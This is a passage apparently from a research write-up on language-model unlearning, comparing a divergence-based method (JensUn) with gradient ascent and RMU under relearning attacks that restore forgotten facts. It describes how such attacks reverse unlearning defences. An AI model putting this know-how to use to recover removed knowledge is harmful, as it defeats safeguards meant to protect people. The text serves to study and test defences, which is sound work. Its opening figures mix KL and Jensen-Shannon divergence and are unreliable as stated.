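KL(p‖m) is the average of ln(p/m), weighted by p. Suppose the developer wants the model to answer "unknown", but it currently gives the fact it is meant to forget with certainty. The divergence is 0.69, its highest possible value. It falls to 0.22 when the model gives each answer half the time, and to zero when the model always says "unknown". Gradient ascent has no such end point, because the error on the fact can keep rising as long as training continues, and the damage to the rest of the model can rise with it.

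After relearning, accuracy on the forgotten facts was 3% with JensUn and 23% with RMU. This counts against the claim that a durable defence has to act on hidden states, and against the prediction by Siddiqui and colleagues that methods acting only on outputs should do poorly. However, RMU is a weak baseline, since Deeb and Roger had already reversed most of its effect, and a comparison with CIR or RepSelect would be more informative. A fair test of a JEPA defence should include JensUn, trained on the same questions with the same compute. If JensUn resists the attacks equally well, the developer has no reason to train a predictor.
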